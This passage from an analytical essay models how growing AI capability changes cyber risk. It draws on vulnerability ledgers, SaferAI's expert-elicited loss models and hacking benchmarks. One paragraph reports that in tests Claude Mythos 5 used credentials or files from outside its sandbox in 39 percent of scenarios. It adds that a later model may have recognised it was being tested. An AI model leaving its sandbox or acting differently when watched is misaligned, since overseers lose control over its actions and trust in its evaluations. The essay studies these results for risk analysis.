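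Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which has used AI to search important software for flaws since April 2026, shows how far the two rates can diverge. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by early November, of which 217 were marked "fixed". In the previous two months, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

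The backlog may be less serious than these figures suggest. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft quietly make to their own products. Anthropic had also made only 19 percent of the findings public, and attackers cannot use a flaw they do not know about. But the flaws may not stay secret. The ledger marks about 1,650 findings as duplicates, and VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that somebody else, possibly an attacker, will find the same flaw.

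The number of recorded flaws therefore measures how hard people and machines are looking. It could rise while software becomes safer.

### From attacks to losses

Records of cybercrime losses are much poorer than flood records. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but they found that sources often give widely different values for the same statistic. Attackers publish little about their operations, and mostly about the successful ones. Victims often stay silent to protect their reputation, and can report only the attacks they have noticed. Ransom payments also vary so much from year to year that even a large effect of AI on yearly losses would be hard to isolate.

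The number of attacks is a poor measure of harm because damage varies widely between attacks. Suppose 990 attacks cost $100,000 each and 10 cost $100 million each. The ten large attacks cause 91 percent of the losses, so if AI doubled their number, total losses would rise by 91 percent. Doubling the number of small attacks would raise total losses by only 9 percent.

A catalogue of exploited flaws doesn't show this difference either. Content management systems, which run websites, account for a third of the flaws Garrity counted, and many of those are in WordPress plugins. A flaw in OpenEMR, which holds records for an estimated 200 million patients, counts the same as a flaw in a little-used plugin. The loss from an attack also depends on backups, insurance and what the victim does, much as a flood depends on the soil and the drains.

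### Slopes from expert judgement

With so little data on losses, an analyst can ask experts for the missing slope. Murray and colleagues, most of the lead writers from the organization SaferAI, built nine scenarios of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each scenario,

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first used past incidents and published statistics to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability. Because the factors multiply, moderate changes in several of them can greatly increase expected losses. If AI doubled the number of attackers, raised attempts per attacker by 20 percent and raised the chance of success from 10 to 15 percent, expected losses would be 3.6 times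 as high, even if the damage per successful attack stayed the same.

They split the chance of success further, into steps such as getting into the network, moving through it and causing damage, and multiplied the chances of completing each step.

The covariate is a score on one of two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws that companies had paid people to find. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks by difficulty and described an AI system by the hardest task it could complete. For each factor and each of five tasks, an expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their numbers.

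Nine of the 43 invited human experts took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, because it required about 50 estimates from each expert in every round. For the other scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, where AI already wrote convincing personal emails. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

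Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. This is possible, but part of the fall came from the method. The original estimates without AI had long upper tails, which raise an average, and the simulated experts often lowered it by giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges.

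In the ransomware scenario for small firms, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70 percent lower. The increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones. Because the estimates are multiplied together, two that are each 70 percent lower make the product about one-eleventh as large.

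The human experts also disagreed with each other, and their estimates of quantities differed more when the benchmark task was harder. One expert gave a value that was a third of the starting value without AI. Another gave the same answer for every task, which implies a slope of zero.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to any of the four factors, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their slope has the first property of a physical covariate, since it comes from a source other than the record of losses. But that source is judgement, whereas the CC rate comes from repeatable laboratory measurements. The slope is best treated as a very wide prior, and there are few data to narrow it.

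Another defect of the benchmark as a covariate is that its score has a maximum. Once a model completes every task, a more capable model cannot score higher. The best scores in the study were still below the maximum, at about 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. But models have already reached the limit on some of the AI Security Institute's separate tasks, where Claude Mythos Preview completed all six that take an expert more than eight hours. Without a limit on tokens, success rates became too high for the institute to calculate a time horizon.

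The models leave out safeguards and defenders' responses. They also don't treat extreme losses separately, although Murray and colleagues expect rare catastrophes to add substantially to the average loss. An expert's range for the average yearly loss is a poor guide to the 100-year loss.

Still, the models are useful regardless of their totals, because someone who rejects the result can point to the factor they disagree with. That is harder to do with a general statement that AI is dangerous. Even this use may be premature in other fields. In July 2026, Anterola and co-workers found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support a numerical estimate.

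### How developers, attackers and defenders change the slope

The latent heat of water is fixed, but an AI developer can change how much hazard comes with a given level of capability. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, so it failed twice as often.

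A model's inclination to act unsafely can change even more. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep an AI agent away from other systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released later that year, did so in 3.1 percent. An analyst who had fitted a slope to earlier models, with capability as the covariate, would have predicted a rise.

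The fall may overstate the improvement in real use. Mythos 5.2's outputs mentioned the possibility of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, and a model whose outputs show this suspicion may behave differently outside tests. This test also measures what a model does unprompted, whereas SaferAI's risk models cover deliberate misuse of AI by people.

Safeguards affect deliberate misuse by limiting who gets the capability. If a share a of attackers can use an AI model fully, and full use multiplies their expected damage by u, total losses grow by the factor

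1 − a + a·u

With u equal to 3, losses triple if every attacker gets access and double if half do. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a term for access, but leave it out themselves because determined attackers could get past the safeguards of 2025. Models whose weights anyone can download further weaken control over access. After a joint British and American test of one such model, Kimi K3, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concluded that a few closed models were no longer the only ones that could take over a weakly defended company network on their own.

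Attackers and defenders also respond to each other. Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt victims' files, and now increasingly only steals them. That switch changes both the damage per attack and the skills an attacker needs. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result. In March the centre had described attacks by AI models as noisy and fairly easy to detect, but attackers have a strong incentive to make them harder to detect.

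The formula that separated warm days from a warmer climate applies here, with capability in place of temperature and defence in place of everything else:

change in hazard ≈ effect of capability + (effect of defence) × (change in defence as capability grows)

Suppose a new generation of models would increase successful attacks by 30 percent if defences stayed the same, but better defences prevent a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Successful attacks then rise by only 4 percent, because 1.30 × 0.80 is 1.04. An analyst who fits a slope to the record finds 4 percent and may conclude that capability hardly matters. But if the next generation has the same effect and arrives before defenders have adapted, successful attacks rise by 30 percent.

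This makes the slope less stable than any in the rainfall chain. Winds and soils alter the response to warming, but building higher flood walls does not change a storm's path.

### The case that hazard is predictable anyway

A serious counterargument is that dangerous skills seem to rise along with general ones. The AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks is close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's results on ordinary software tasks. An analyst could pool the two kinds of data, as hydrologists pool records from different gauges, and forecast hacking ability from a longer and better record of general ability.

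Moonshot's experiment can also support this view. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on the hacking test even without the cyberattack material in its training data, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor. If repairing and attacking software take the same skills, removing some of the training data may delay the hazard without changing its direction much.

Bottlenecks may also be a source of regularity. If an attack has three steps with success chances of 90, 90 and 20 percent, its overall chance of success is 16 percent. Making the first two steps certain raises that only to 20 percent, while doubling the chance at the third raises it to 32 percent. An analyst who knows the hardest step can therefore watch for progress there and ignore much of the rest. The number of flaws exploited soon after publication, steady at about 200, might likewise reflect a limit on attackers that will persist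 for some years.

The first argument is strong for capability. General progress probably makes it possible to predict that next year's models will be better at hacking, and roughly by how much. But the institute's estimated doubling time shortened from 8 to 4.7 months in one revision, and the next models were ahead of the new trend too. The argument also does not show how attacks will change as capability grows, since the same skill helps defenders find and repair flaws.

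Bottlenecks are a less dependable guide because they can disappear. The simulated experts in the SaferAI study often mentioned narrow obstacles that, once overcome, would greatly increase what attackers could do. In a scenario about sabotaging large infrastructure, they expected no meaningful help with sophisticated break-ins from current AI, but did expect it from a model that completed the whole benchmark. A forecast that relied on this obstacle would be accurate only until the obstacle was overcome. Similarly, when fluid is injected into intact rock, its volume limits the earthquakes only until it reaches an existing fault.

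Better tests could show which obstacles matter. Controlled trials could compare attacks on realistic networks with and without AI, at several levels of defence, measuring one factor at a time. Murray and colleagues would prefer such trials to expert estimates, but note that they are costly and sometimes practically impossible, as with state espionage. Trials can also only test models that already exist.

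The flaw counts for late 2026 will provide an easier test. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 published flaws in the first eight months of the year, and VulnCheck counted 93,450 by 9 November. If the two counts are comparable, the pace of publication has roughly doubled since August. If attackers still exploit only about 200 of the second half's flaws within a month of publication, a limit on attackers is the better explanation. If that number doubles as well, the supply of flaws matters more than it appeared to in the first half of the year.
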